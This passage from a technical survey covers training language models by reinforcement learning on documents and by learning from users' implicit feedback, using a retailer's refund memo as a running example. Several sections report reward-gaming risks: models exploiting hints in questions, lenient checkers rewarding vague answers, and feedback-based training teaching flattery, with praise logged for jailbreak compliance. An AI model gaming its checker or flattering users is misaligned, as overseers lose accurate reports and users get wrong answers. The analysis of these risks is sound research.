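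The method requires a lot of compute. A run of 1,000 steps, with 256 positions per step and eight attempts at each position, generates about two million reasoned responses to learn from 256,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels. Dong and colleagues present the method as a way to bring RL to general web text, but they trained only on mathematics.

Exact matching is hard to cheat, but it gives 0 to a model that writes "require" where the memo has "need". In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore have the model predict a whole sentence, and a second model judges whether the prediction means the same as the real sentence. In some tasks the model also sees the sentence after the gap. The text came from Wikipedia, scientific papers and online discussions, plus selected mathematics questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers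 before and after RL. Both models in the table had already had SFT on following instructions.

| Test | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Llama 3.2 3B before | Llama 3.2 3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 77.8 | 80.8 | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 59.7 | 64.8 | 34.7 | 36.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 31.3 | 39.4 | 16.7 | 28.3 |

Llama's jump on GPQA-Diamond overstates how much it improved. Random guessing would score 25% because each question has four options, so a model that scores 16.7% is probably failing to give its answers in the expected form. The results also don't include a model trained on the same text by ordinary next-token prediction, so they show that the method helps but not that it beats training that uses less compute.

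Later work varies the method. In *PretrainZero*, the model chooses which pieces of Wikipedia to hide, and Qwen3-4B gained 8.4 points on MMLU-Pro. *RLP* (2025) gives a reward at every token of any text, without a separate checker.

*From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) calls such scores pseudo-rewards, because raw text provides no objective check of correctness. In the memo, a reader can't work out the word "regional" from the text before it, since the company could just as well have chosen the district manager. A match shows only that the model continued the text as the author did. Prediction rewards make most sense where later text follows from earlier text, as it does in a proof but seldom does in company rules.

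### Writing questions with answer keys

*Webscale-RL* (Cen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) converts documents into questions with short, checkable answers. Volcengine's *RL系列*, a Chinese-language guide to the method, describes the stages. The pipeline filters out poor documents, labels each remaining one by subject, and assigns it several personas (kinds of reader who might ask about it). A language model then writes a question and answer for each persona. For the memo, the personas might include a customer who asks who approves a refund of 620 euros and a store manager who asks whether she can approve it herself. A final stage checks quality.

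The resulting dataset has 1.2 million questions in more than nine subject areas. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on them with GRPO did better than one that continued pretraining on the source documents, and reached the same performance with up to 100 times fewer tokens. That doesn't mean 100 times less computation, because RL generates several responses to every question, and another model has to write and check the questions. The tests measured general skills such as mathematics and programming, but not whether the model remembered what the documents said.

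Many texts have no short answer to extract. For these, *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions. A language model (GPT-5 in the paper) replaces an important step in the text with a gap and writes plausible wrong alternatives. The model in training sees the text with the gap and the options in random order, and a program checks its choice. The memo might become "Refunds above 500 euros need ___", with "the approval of the regional manager" among nine options.

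Lu and colleagues tried removing the answer options and having another model judge what the student wrote in the gap. The student then failed every attempt on more than 83% of the mathematics tasks, largely because it ignored the gap and solved the whole problem from scratch.

They built more than 700,000 tasks from a mathematics forum, programming problems that lacked tests, and science textbooks to give new material to models that had exhausted their earlier tasks. For one heavily trained model, only about 25% of its 136,000 earlier tasks still produced the mix of successes and failures that GRPO needs, compared with about 70% of the new tasks. The next table shows what happened to Qwen3-4B-Instruct after 333 steps on the older tasks.

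| Further training | Mathematics | Programming | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 53.5% | 64.4% |
| 156 more steps, old tasks | 70.4% | 53.9% | 62.9% |
| 270 more steps, new tasks added | 73.8% | 55.7% | 66.8% |

The runs differ in length, but the run on old tasks was already getting worse in two of the three areas, so training it for more steps probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

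A second experiment is closer to a company's situation. Lu and colleagues made 180,000 tasks from cybersecurity web pages and trained the same model for 100 steps. Its average over three security tests rose from 74.6% to 79.0%. Most of the gain came from one test on security threats, where the model improved from 63.4% to 73.8%. That test is also multiple choice, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format.

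*ARES* (2026) writes a weighted rubric for each question, which suits answers too long to check against a simple answer key. *LongRLVR* (2026) makes 46,000 questions about documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens and leaves the document in the prompt during training, so the model learns to find and use evidence rather than remember it. This may be the more useful skill for a retailer that already has a search system.

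### Training the writer instead of the reader

SEAL, from Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, applies RL at a different point. It rewards a model for writing text that another copy of the model can learn from. One round goes as follows:

1. Show the model a passage and have it write five lists of the passage's implications.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each list, using LoRA.
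3. Ask each copy questions about the passage without showing it the passage. The copy's accuracy is the reward for the list.
4. Do this for 50 passages, keep the best list for each, and train the model by SFT to write lists like those.

The facts therefore enter the weights through supervised fine-tuning, and RL affects only how the model writes. GRPO proved unstable here, which is why the last step simply imitates the winners. After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD passages it hadn't seen during RL:

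| Text used to teach the passages | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own lists, before RL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

With one passage at a time, RL made a small model's lists about as useful as those of the much stronger GPT-4.1. With 200 passages together, RL added 2.8 points, or 27 questions out of 974. This took a lot of computation because each list needed three fine-tuning runs to get a reliable score. One round took 750 runs and about six hours on two data-centre GPUs. RL also needed ready-made questions for every passage it used, which companies rarely have. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions itself.

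These results came from only five lists per passage. Tang and colleagues included SEAL in their 2026 SQuAD comparison, which used the same 200 passages and far more generated text. SEAL scored highest with the fewest generated texts, but SPA's fixed prompts were ahead by about 27 texts per passage. SEAL levelled off at 74.2%, whereas simple paraphrasing reached 86.9%.

SEAL's text had become repetitive. A file compressor shrank it to about a nineteenth of its size, compared with a fifth for the paraphrases. The reward probably encouraged this, because it scored each list separately and gave no credit for differing from the others. A model trained this way settles on one effective style, which is fine for five lists but wasteful for thousands. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SEAL, which was never trained to write at that scale. Still, a company that can afford to generate plenty of text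 is better off using ordinary prompts than training a model to write it.

### Can RL teach a missing fact?

Thinking Machines state that RL cannot teach new knowledge well. They didn't test this directly, but the policy gradient gives a good reason to believe it, because an RL update can reward only text that the model has sampled. The assistant writes "regional" in 5% of its answers, so RL regularly has successes to reinforce. The unfamiliar surname in the previous section had a probability of 0.0001 and needed about 600 steps even with reverse KL. By the same arithmetic, RL with a reward of 1 or 0 would need more than 6,000 steps, and each step would need tens of thousands of responses to include the right name reliably.

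RL is much better at making a model use the abilities it already has than at giving it new ones. Li and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-4B solved competition problems in a single attempt and in at least one of eight attempts. On one set, RL raised the single-attempt score from 65.9% to 77.1%, but the eight-attempt score only from 91.8% to 92.1%. The model could already reach almost all of those answers and became more consistent at giving them. On a harder set, the eight-attempt score rose from 40.3% to 45.3%, so RL may sometimes do more than improve consistency. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also reports that RL can widen the range of what a model produces when applied early in pretraining. But it finds that the model's performance before RL predicts how well RL will work, and that relevant pretraining data matter more than model size.

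Those experiments concern mathematics, where a model can reason its way to an answer it has never seen. The random digit tables in the previous section are a closer comparison for learning facts. Reverse-KL distillation on the student's own text worked poorly on those tables. RL also depends on the student's own text and gets less information from it, so it would probably do worse, although that experiment didn't include RL.

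RL can still teach new knowledge when there are few possible answers. If the retailer has four kinds of manager, the assistant will soon guess the right one, and RL will reinforce that answer. Thinking Machines note that repeated RL on one prompt often makes a model memorize the final answer. That is a fault in mathematics training, but it's what the retailer wants here. The assistant is unlikely to guess a six-digit product code, which has a million possible values, and a simple checker gives no credit for getting five digits right.

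Multiple choice makes the guessing easier by putting the answer in the prompt. With nine options, a random guess is right 11% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 61%. However, a model that can pick the regional manager from a list may still be unable to name her without one. Lu and colleagues' model did improve on tests without options, but those mostly measured reasoning. A safer approach for the retailer would be to teach the fact first with SFT on rewritten text, then use RL to make the assistant apply it reliably.

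### Information and computing time

Thinking Machines explain RL's inefficiency in terms of information. One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A reward of 1 or 0 therefore carries at most one bit, whether the response has ten tokens or ten thousand. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

information per response = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

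| Situation | Chance of success | Bits per response |
|---|---|---|
| An even chance | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Blind guess among nine options | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| "Regional" without the memo | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| An unfamiliar surname | 0.0001 | 0.0015 |

The six-digit code contains about 20 bits, so a trainer would need at least 20 right-or-wrong verdicts to convey it, even with perfectly chosen guesses. RL would need more because its guesses are far from perfect. On-policy distillation scores every token, so it can teach more in a longer response.

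This argument only gives an upper limit on how much a model learns. For example, most token scores in "That needs approval from the regional manager" are close to zero, so they teach the model little. Quality also matters, since a thousand bits from a mistaken teacher are less useful than one bit from a reliable answer key.

The savings are still large in practice. Thinking Machines quote these figures from the technical report on Qwen3, Alibaba's model family. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition.

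| Training | AIME 2024 | Graduate science | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: SFT on a teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation instead | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher in a tenth of the time, though that doesn't include the time spent training the teacher. Thinking Machines made their own attempt with a similar model and raised its score from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps of distillation. In their test from the first section, where both methods began from the same starting point, distillation took 7 to 10 times fewer steps than RL. Some of the saving in computation came from shorter responses and smaller batches, which hurt distillation less than RL.

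Distillation can also work with very few questions. Thinking Machines trained on a single mathematics problem for 20 steps, with 256 responses per step, and the student approximately matched its teacher on the whole competition. This is encouraging for a company with only a few hundred good questions, but the experiment tested reasoning skill, and one question about refunds can't teach a model the rules on exchanges.

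Distillation has an even greater advantage over RL for documents, because a model with the memo in its prompt is often a good enough teacher. RL is more attractive when having the document in the prompt isn't enough. If the assistant has to combine several tax rules and often gets the sum wrong even with all of them in its prompt, there is no good teacher, but a program can still check the result.

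### Bad questions, bad keys and bad checkers

In RL, the harm from a wrong answer key depends on how often the model already gives that wrong answer, whereas SFT would teach the mistake however rare it is. Suppose the key for the refund question is "store manager", which the assistant already answers 70% of the time. RL would keep rewarding that answer and soon remove the small probability of the correct one, "regional". Now suppose the key is "district manager", which the assistant writes once in a thousand answers. Fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers would contain it. In the other groups every reward is 0, so training on them has no effect.

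RL is thus partly protected against random errors but not against errors the model shares, which a question writer from the same model family is likely to make. In *LongRLVR*, one model both wrote and graded the questions, and only those graded above 9 out of 10 were kept. A strict threshold removes careless questions, but it won't catch those based on a passage that the model misreads the same way when writing and grading. A different model would be a better grader. The retailer could also have its assistant answer every question several times with the document in the prompt, and ask a person to look at the questions where most answers disagree with the key.

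Ambiguous questions can cause careful answers to be marked wrong. For example, the answer to "Who approves refunds?" depends on the amount. If the answer key lists only "regional manager", a strict checker may reject an answer that explains the 500-euro limit, and RL then trains the assistant to leave the limit out. *ARES* checks that each question makes sense without the document, which would catch many ambiguous questions.

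Outdated documents create a similar problem across questions. If half the answer keys for questions about a 400-euro refund follow the old memo and half follow the new one, the answers "regional" and "store" each earn an average reward of 0.5, so the reward doesn't favor the current rule.

Some questions give away their own answers, such as "Which regional official approves large refunds?" *PretrainRL pipeline* (Cen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the documentation for the Webscale-RL code, lists a check for such leaks. A question that the model always gets right only wastes computation, but a subtle hint is worse because RL rewards the model for finding hints.

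Lu and colleagues saw something like this with three options per question, where their model tended to look for flaws in the options instead of working out the missing step. With nine options this worked less often, and over 70% of the mathematics tasks produced a useful mix of successes and failures. For the noisier web pages, they also discarded tasks that the model got right in all 16 attempts. A further check would be to show the model only the options, without the passage. If it still does much better than one in nine, the wrong options are too easy to spot.

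The checker can be too strict or too lenient. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) finds that fixed rules work poorly when the reference answer is free-form text. Li and colleagues first used a model as the checker, but it was too strict. It required the prediction to have exactly the content of the next sentence, and the student often wrote a good continuation that covered two or three sentences. They then accepted any prediction that matched the beginning of the text that followed. Training became steadier and mathematics scores rose. In principle, the looser rule favours short, safe predictions, but the better scores suggest that the student didn't rely on them.

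A lenient checker is more dangerous, because RL trains the model to give whatever answers the checker accepts. If it passes "a manager has to approve it" or "the store manager or the regional manager", such answers will become more common, since a vague answer is wrong less often than a specific one. Zweiger and colleagues' grading prompt allows extra information only if the response fully conveys the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. A rubric could be stricter, giving separate points for naming the regional manager, stating the limit and naming nobody else. It's also worth having a person read some of the highest-scoring answers late in training, when any weakness in the checker will be easiest to see.

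## Finding feedback in conversations and imitating what users accepted

A company that trains a model on documents has to write its own questions, but its conversation logs already contain questions from real customers. Sometimes the customer's next message also shows whether the answer helped. This is implicit feedback, because the customer didn't give it as a rating. Before training on it, the company has to find the messages in which customers react to the answer rather than to something else, and label each reaction as favourable or not.

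### What a log contains

Suppose the assistant wrongly tells five customers that the store manager can approve a refund of 620 euros. The first presses the thumbs-down button. The second writes "No, it's the regional manager", and the third rephrases the question. The fourth thanks the assistant and goes to find the store manager, and the fifth closes the window. Only the first two reactions make it clear that the answer was wrong.

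Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted the reactions in users' own text into five types. They hand-labelled 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 models, and found feedback in about a third of them. The examples in this table are invented for the refund question.

| Reaction | Example | Cases |
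|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "I mean, who signs off the refund?" | 37 |
| Asks for something the answer should have covered | "Are you sure she can do that alone?" | 24 |
| Corrects the answer | "No, it's the regional manager" | 18 |
| Rejects the answer without correcting it | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Approves | "Great, thank you" | 9 |

A repeated request doesn't show what was wrong with the first answer, but if the second answer is better, the log contains a worse and a better answer to almost the same question.

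Silence and departure are not in the table because they leave no text to interpret. *TRACE* (2026) does use them in its system for finding failures in the logs of AI agents. It gives full weight to a thumbs-down, a failed tool call or an abrupt end to the session, and a weight of 0.8 or 0.5 to signs such as rephrasing, frustration or a sudden change of topic. This is reasonable for choosing which conversations to investigate, where a false alarm does little harm. It would be risky for labelling training data, because customers also leave when they have got the right answer.

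### How common is usable feedback?

Estimates differ widely even for the same data. Four papers have counted the feedback in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations between users and ChatGPT: *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Language models labelled the messages for the first three rows below, and people labelled them for the last.

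| Study | Messages counted | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | all, in conversations of several turns | 4% | 1% |
| Peng and colleagues | follow-ups | 17% | 1% |
| Jin and colleagues | follow-ups | 36%, plus 7% bare repeats | 2% |
| Liu and colleagues | follow-ups in 34 conversations | 92%, including a few positive | |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as feedback. If a user asks for a story and then asks for a sadder ending, the second message might be a complaint or the next request. Jin and colleagues counted messages that refine an earlier request, while Peng and colleagues counted only explicit feedback. Liu and colleagues' small sample also contained many long conversations, and feedback becomes more common as a conversation goes on. In Jin and colleagues' count, it made up 83% of user messages after the fifth turn.

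The studies all found that approval is rare. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran an automatic labeller over the million LMSYS conversations in 2024, it found about 174,000 pieces of feedback, of which only around 10,000 were positive. Users have more reason to correct an assistant than to thank it, because a correction helps them get a better answer. A method that learns only from accepted answers therefore leaves most of the log unused.

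### How often the labels are right

The usual labeller is a language model that receives the conversation and a description of each kind of feedback. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out the descriptions and just asked the model to find signs of satisfaction and rate them from 1 to 5, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched the feedback people had marked. With the five types of feedback described in the prompt, it returned 134 passages, of which 58 (43%) were correct. Those 58 were 57% of the 101 cases people had marked. Asking for a confidence rating didn't help, because the model gave the top rating more than 96% of the time.

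Later work used stronger models and longer descriptions. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o nine criteria for satisfaction, such as gratitude and praise, and nine for dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision or a complaint about a factual error. Its agreement with human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, about as high as agreement between the experts themselves. Liu and colleagues found that the cheaper GPT-4o-mini did much worse on whole conversations. It missed 64% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback.

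Different schemes can also give opposite labels to the same message. When a customer asks a relevant follow-up question, Don-Yehiya and colleagues' scheme often counts it as pointing out something missing and labels it negative. Peng and colleagues treat such questions as a sign of engagement and label them positive. Both readings are sometimes right, so the retailer should check a sample of its own conversations before choosing one.

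All these tests compare one reader's judgments with another's. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead compared automatic labels with users' own reports. In its 107 conversations with ChatGPT, 17.8% of the 824 user messages followed an answer that the user had marked as unsatisfying. The paper scored each detector by its precision (the share of its flags that were correct), averaged over looser and stricter thresholds. Random guessing would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when given only the user's message and 20% when also given the assistant's answer, partly because it labelled ordinary changes of topic as dissatisfaction. The best detectors reached about 33%.

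A small trained model did almost as well from the assistant's answer alone (32.0%) as from the user's reply (33.1%). The dataset is too small for fine comparisons, but the overall result is discouraging. Many dissatisfied users apparently write nothing that shows it, and even a better classifier couldn't detect their dissatisfaction from the text. Comparing a message with the same user's previous one did help, since a user who suddenly writes just "SHORTER" is probably annoyed.

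### Keeping the accepted answers

The simplest way to train on labelled conversations is to keep the answers that users accepted, discard the rest, and run supervised fine-tuning on what remains. How well this works depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If p is the chance that an answer is right, a the chance that a user accepts a right answer, and b the chance that a user accepts a wrong one, then

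share of failures among kept answers = (1 − p) × b ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

Filtering by acceptance is least reliable for the questions the assistant gets wrong most often. Suppose customers accept wrong answers only a tenth as often as right ones. For a question the assistant gets right half the time, 9% of the kept answers are wrong. For the refund question, which it gets right 5% of the time, 66% are wrong.

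In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 8,400 answers that had received positive feedback. A human judge preferred the result to the original model in 77% of comparisons. But the original was a pretrained model that had never learned to chat, so training on almost any conversations would have helped. With GPT-4 as the judge, the fine-tuned model won 78% of comparisons, and a model trained on randomly chosen chats won 75%. With two other automatic judges, the gap between these two models was 4 and 6 points. The feedback seems to have helped, but most of the improvement came from training on chats of any kind.

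*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger improvement in a game where a person and a model saw the same ten abstract shapes and the person described, over several turns, which ones the model should select. After each round of about 330 games, the original 8-billion-parameter model labelled every move based on what the player wrote next. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the moves labelled positive. Over six rounds, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%.

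The players were real people, but the conditions were unusually good for finding feedback. The player knew the right shapes, reacted to each selection immediately, and had no reason to be polite about a mistake. The labelling was also easier than the task, because a model can recognise "no, undo that" without knowing which shape looks like a bat.

### Pairing a rejected answer with a better one

Complaints are far more common than thanks, so most recent methods use them. They take the answer a user rejected, have a model write a revision that deals with the complaint, and train on the pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the revised answer more likely relative to the rejected one. With π for the model in training and π₀ for a frozen copy of its starting point, the loss is

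loss = −log σ( β × [log(π(revised) / π₀(revised)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))] )

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the pair counts. For the refund question, where the answers differ mainly in one word, a small training step raises the logit of "regional", lowers that of "store" by the same amount, and leaves that of "anything else" unchanged. Training on a pair therefore avoids the problem from the first section, where penalizing "store" moved most of its probability to "anything else".

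Shi and colleagues built 20,281 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from WildChat. GPT-4 summarised what each dissatisfied user wanted, and a model then wrote the preferred answer with that summary in its prompt. In one version, GPT-4 wrote the preferred answer, and the rejected answer was the one the user had complained about. In the other, the model to be trained wrote the preferred answer with the summary and the rejected answer without it. The researchers trained each model with SFT on the preferred answers and then with DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rather than a user chooses the better answer to each prompt. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test, adjusted for answer length.

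| Model | Before | User feedback, own answers | UltraFeedback, own answers | User feedback, GPT-4 answers | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 29.0% | 27.2% | 34.9% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3 | 22.9% | 30.1% | 28.8% | 34.2% | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 42.6% | 38.3% | 39.4% | 40.6% |

User feedback did better in five of the six comparisons, usually by about two points. Preference training without user feedback would have produced most of each gain.

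Jin and colleagues had the model revise its own answers and discarded revisions that a reward model scored lower than the original. They also ran experiments in mathematics, with simulated users who said only which step looked wrong. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. In their chat experiments, preference training worked better than SFT on the revised answers alone, and filtering out poor pairs was essential.

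Liu and colleagues had less success. They trained two older 7-billion-parameter models on GPT-4o-mini's answers to requests from WildChat. GPT-4o-mini wrote some answers using the user's complaint and others from the original request alone. They also tried Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label on each original answer. GPT-4 graded the models' answers on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests.

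| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, labelled good or bad (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers to those requests, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

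Training on answers revised to address the user's complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench but did worse on WildBench than training on fresh answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on the revised answers teaches a model to guess at wishes the user hasn't stated, which makes its answers worse when the request is already precise. For example, if a customer asks for the refund rules and then complains that the answer was too long, the revised answer is short, but nothing in the original question explains why. A model trained on such questions and revised answers may leave needed detail out of other answers.

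Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) blame the graders instead in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. The researchers inserted faults into good answers to hard questions, for example by swapping a cause with its effect, and had models repair the answers with and without simulated feedback. Qwen3-8B fixed 78% of the faults when the feedback explained what to change and 43% without feedback. In a smaller test, telling the model only that something was wrong added 10 points, identifying the problem added 17, and explaining the fix added 32.

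They then looked at cases where only the repair made with feedback had fixed the fault. A stronger model judged which answer was better, and it picked the fixed one 81% of the time for Qwen3-8B's repairs but only 55% for those of the more capable Gemini 3 Flash. On real conversations the figures were 54% and 34%, although human and automatic checks of whether those problems had been fixed agreed only weakly. The judge could also declare a tie, so it didn't necessarily prefer the unfixed answer in the remaining cases.

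This criticism is fair, but it can't explain all of Liu and colleagues' results, because GPT-4 graded both of their tests, and using the complaint raised one score while lowering the other. A judge should be given the complaint before it compares a revision with the original. Shi and colleagues also found that GPT-4 often preferred answers that ignored the user's wishes until it received those wishes as a checklist.

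### A reward model built from reactions

A fixed set of pairs covers only questions that users have already asked. Peng and colleagues instead used reactions to train a reward model, which can score answers to new questions. They labelled WildChat messages at five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and dropped the neutral ones, which left 186,000 examples at four levels. The reward model estimates the chance that a user's reaction y would be above each level, and adds the chances up:

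reward = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

For example, if the three chances for an answer are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, its reward is 2.6. The training loss uses the order of the levels without requiring the steps between them to be equal.

The 8-billion-parameter version outperformed at least seven established reward models on a hard test of telling correct answers from attractive but wrong ones, scoring 69.7% against 62.8% for the best of the others. It did worse than most of them on RewardBench, an older general test. Peng and colleagues then used this version to choose the best and worst of several answers by Llama 3.1 8B, and trained Llama on these pairs with DPO. When Llama wrote new answers throughout training, its average over six tests rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 58.6% when the answers were all written beforehand. This fits the pattern in earlier sections that training on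 new text from the current model improves results enough to justify the extra computation.

Users often complain when an assistant correctly refuses a dangerous request, and the labeller at first counted these complaints against the refusal. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels, only about 0.3% of the data. With the correction, the reward model preferred a proper refusal in 90% of test cases, up from 29%. But its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer should win, fell from 97% to 72%.

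### Training every night on simulated reactions

Most of these experiments update a model once or a few times. A deployed assistant could learn from its users every day, and each update would then affect the conversations used for the next. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with simulated users in 127 runs lasting up to a year. The agents were Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough for a phone or laptop.

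Most runs used the smaller model in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day, the agent tried 30 shopping tasks, and the user reacted to each attempt. A judge decided which attempts to keep. Overnight, SFT on the kept attempts updated a LoRA adapter, with some recent examples replayed. The agent then took a test of 50 other tasks, scored from 0 to 100 by how well each purchase matched the request. It scored about 13 before training. The first experiment compared five arrangements, with five runs each:

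| Who decides what to keep | Evidence used | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | the shop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | the kind of reaction the user chose to give, never misread | 42 |
| The agent | its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The agent, hearing the user | the same, plus the user's words | 23 |
| No training | none | 14 |

Filtering by the stated verdict kept no failures, but it kept at most seven attempts per run, and the runs ended between 14 and 61. Agents that judged their own work averaged 55 by day 7, or 45 if they also heard the user, but every one of these runs then declined. In a separate experiment, five agents that heard the user trained for a year, peaking at 52 on about day 6 and ending at 5. One run that used the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 from the second week to the end of the year. Changing the design of the adapter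 didn't prevent the decline.

Retries may explain part of the gap. In all runs except those judged by the true outcome, the agent got one retry after a judge rejected its attempt, and a successful retry supplied a DPO pair.

Kongsilp then gave the job to a separate model that read only the request and the user's reaction, and didn't change during a run. It went through three versions. From the second version on, the simulated users behaved more like real people, replying vaguely and giving up politely.

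| Version of the reader | Simulated users | Five runs on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from WildReward's labels | plain | four at 34 to 59, one at 6 |
| Learned from a larger model's labels | realistic | two at 55 and 57, three at 0 to 3 |
| First asks whether the user gave a clear verdict | realistic | four at 53 to 60, one at 0 |

The second version failed because the reader treated polite messages from unhappy shoppers as approval. In one attempt the agent bought nothing, and the shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. The reader gave this the top score with 92% confidence. Each of the three runs that collapsed had trained on one to three such messages on the first night, and by the next day it scored almost nothing. A larger reader might not solve this, because the 32-billion-parameter model that supplied the labels interpreted half of the politely unhappy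 and sarcastic messages as approval, even though it had written them.

The third version ignored silence, moving on and thanks for effort. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1% of polite give-ups and complaints for success, compared with 16% for the second version, but it also missed more genuine approval. However, Kongsilp wrote the simulated shopper and then put an example very close to the shopper's give-up message in the reader's labelling guide, so the test was not independent.

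Scores eventually fell even when few of the kept attempts were failures. Kongsilp extended the third version's runs to 60 days. In the four that hadn't collapsed, no more than 10% of the kept attempts were failures, but the runs kept only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 under the true outcome. Their scores fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, which was no better than self-judgment. The cause is unknown. One obvious possibility is that they kept too few attempts, but the first version's runs kept even fewer and held their gains for two weeks. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two kept attempts a day would help to settle whether scarcity caused the decline.

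Across 97 runs, those with a higher share of failures among their kept attempts tended to score lower on day 14. The Spearman correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a higher share of failures always went with a lower score. This correlation is partly circular, because an agent that has already collapsed produces only failures. The first night provides better evidence, since all the runs started from about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Twelve of the other thirteen ended at 28 or above, and the exception never kept anything.

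This analysis requires knowing the true outcome of every attempt, which a simulation provides but a company's logs rarely do. The simulation can show that a few failures for which customers thanked the agent can ruin an agent trained on them. It can't show how often real customers thank an agent for a failure, because Kongsilp chose that rate for the simulated shop.

The collapse may also have been this large only because the model was very small. Training on true outcomes raised the share of test tasks in which the agent bought something from 19% to 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better, so it had mainly learned to press the buy button. When a user politely gives up, the agent has often bought nothing, so training on those attempts teaches it not to buy. A larger model that already completes its purchases might be harder to damage this way.

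### Customers who can't see the result

In the shop, users knew whether they had received the right product. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer never sees. Gemini 3 Flash played the customer. The customers' thanks were clear and sincere, and the reader interpreted them correctly, but 80% of the attempts it kept were failures. Over 30 days, the 1.7-billion-parameter agent's success rate fell from 23% to 4%.

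Training on the true outcome also lowered that agent's score, to 13%. About three quarters of its successes came from airline tasks, so it practised those most, and it improved on them but got worse at the other two kinds of task. With only three runs of each type, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance, although the two sets of runs ended far apart on airline tasks (2% and 35%).

Before any training, customers gave a clear yes after 30% of failed airline tasks but only 6% of successful ones. One likely reason is that the right response in some airline tasks is to refuse, and customers are unlikely to say yes to a refusal. On retail tasks, a clear yes was more common after successes (50%) than after failures (6%). A company could therefore treat a clear yes as a sign of success for some kinds of request and not others, if it checks a sample of outcomes for each kind.

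The customer with the 620-euro refund is in the same position as those airline customers. She may well thank the assistant, since she won't learn of the mistake until she gets to the shop. The retailer could wait a day before labelling a conversation or, better, link it to the refund record to see who finally approved the payment. Kongsilp suggests learning from consequences such as returned goods and cancelled bookings. These consequences arrive late and can have other causes, but politeness doesn't affect them.

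### Reactions to something other than the answer

A customer who learns that she needs the regional manager may reply "That's ridiculous" because she is angry about the rule, even though the answer is correct. A labeller will probably record a rejection, and training would then make the correct answer less likely. Peng and colleagues' mislabelled refusals are another example of this error. Praise can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that many of the LMSYS requests that drew praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and the users were thanking the model for complying. Rewarding whatever pleases people can also teach a model to flatter them, and some users may plant misleading feedback.

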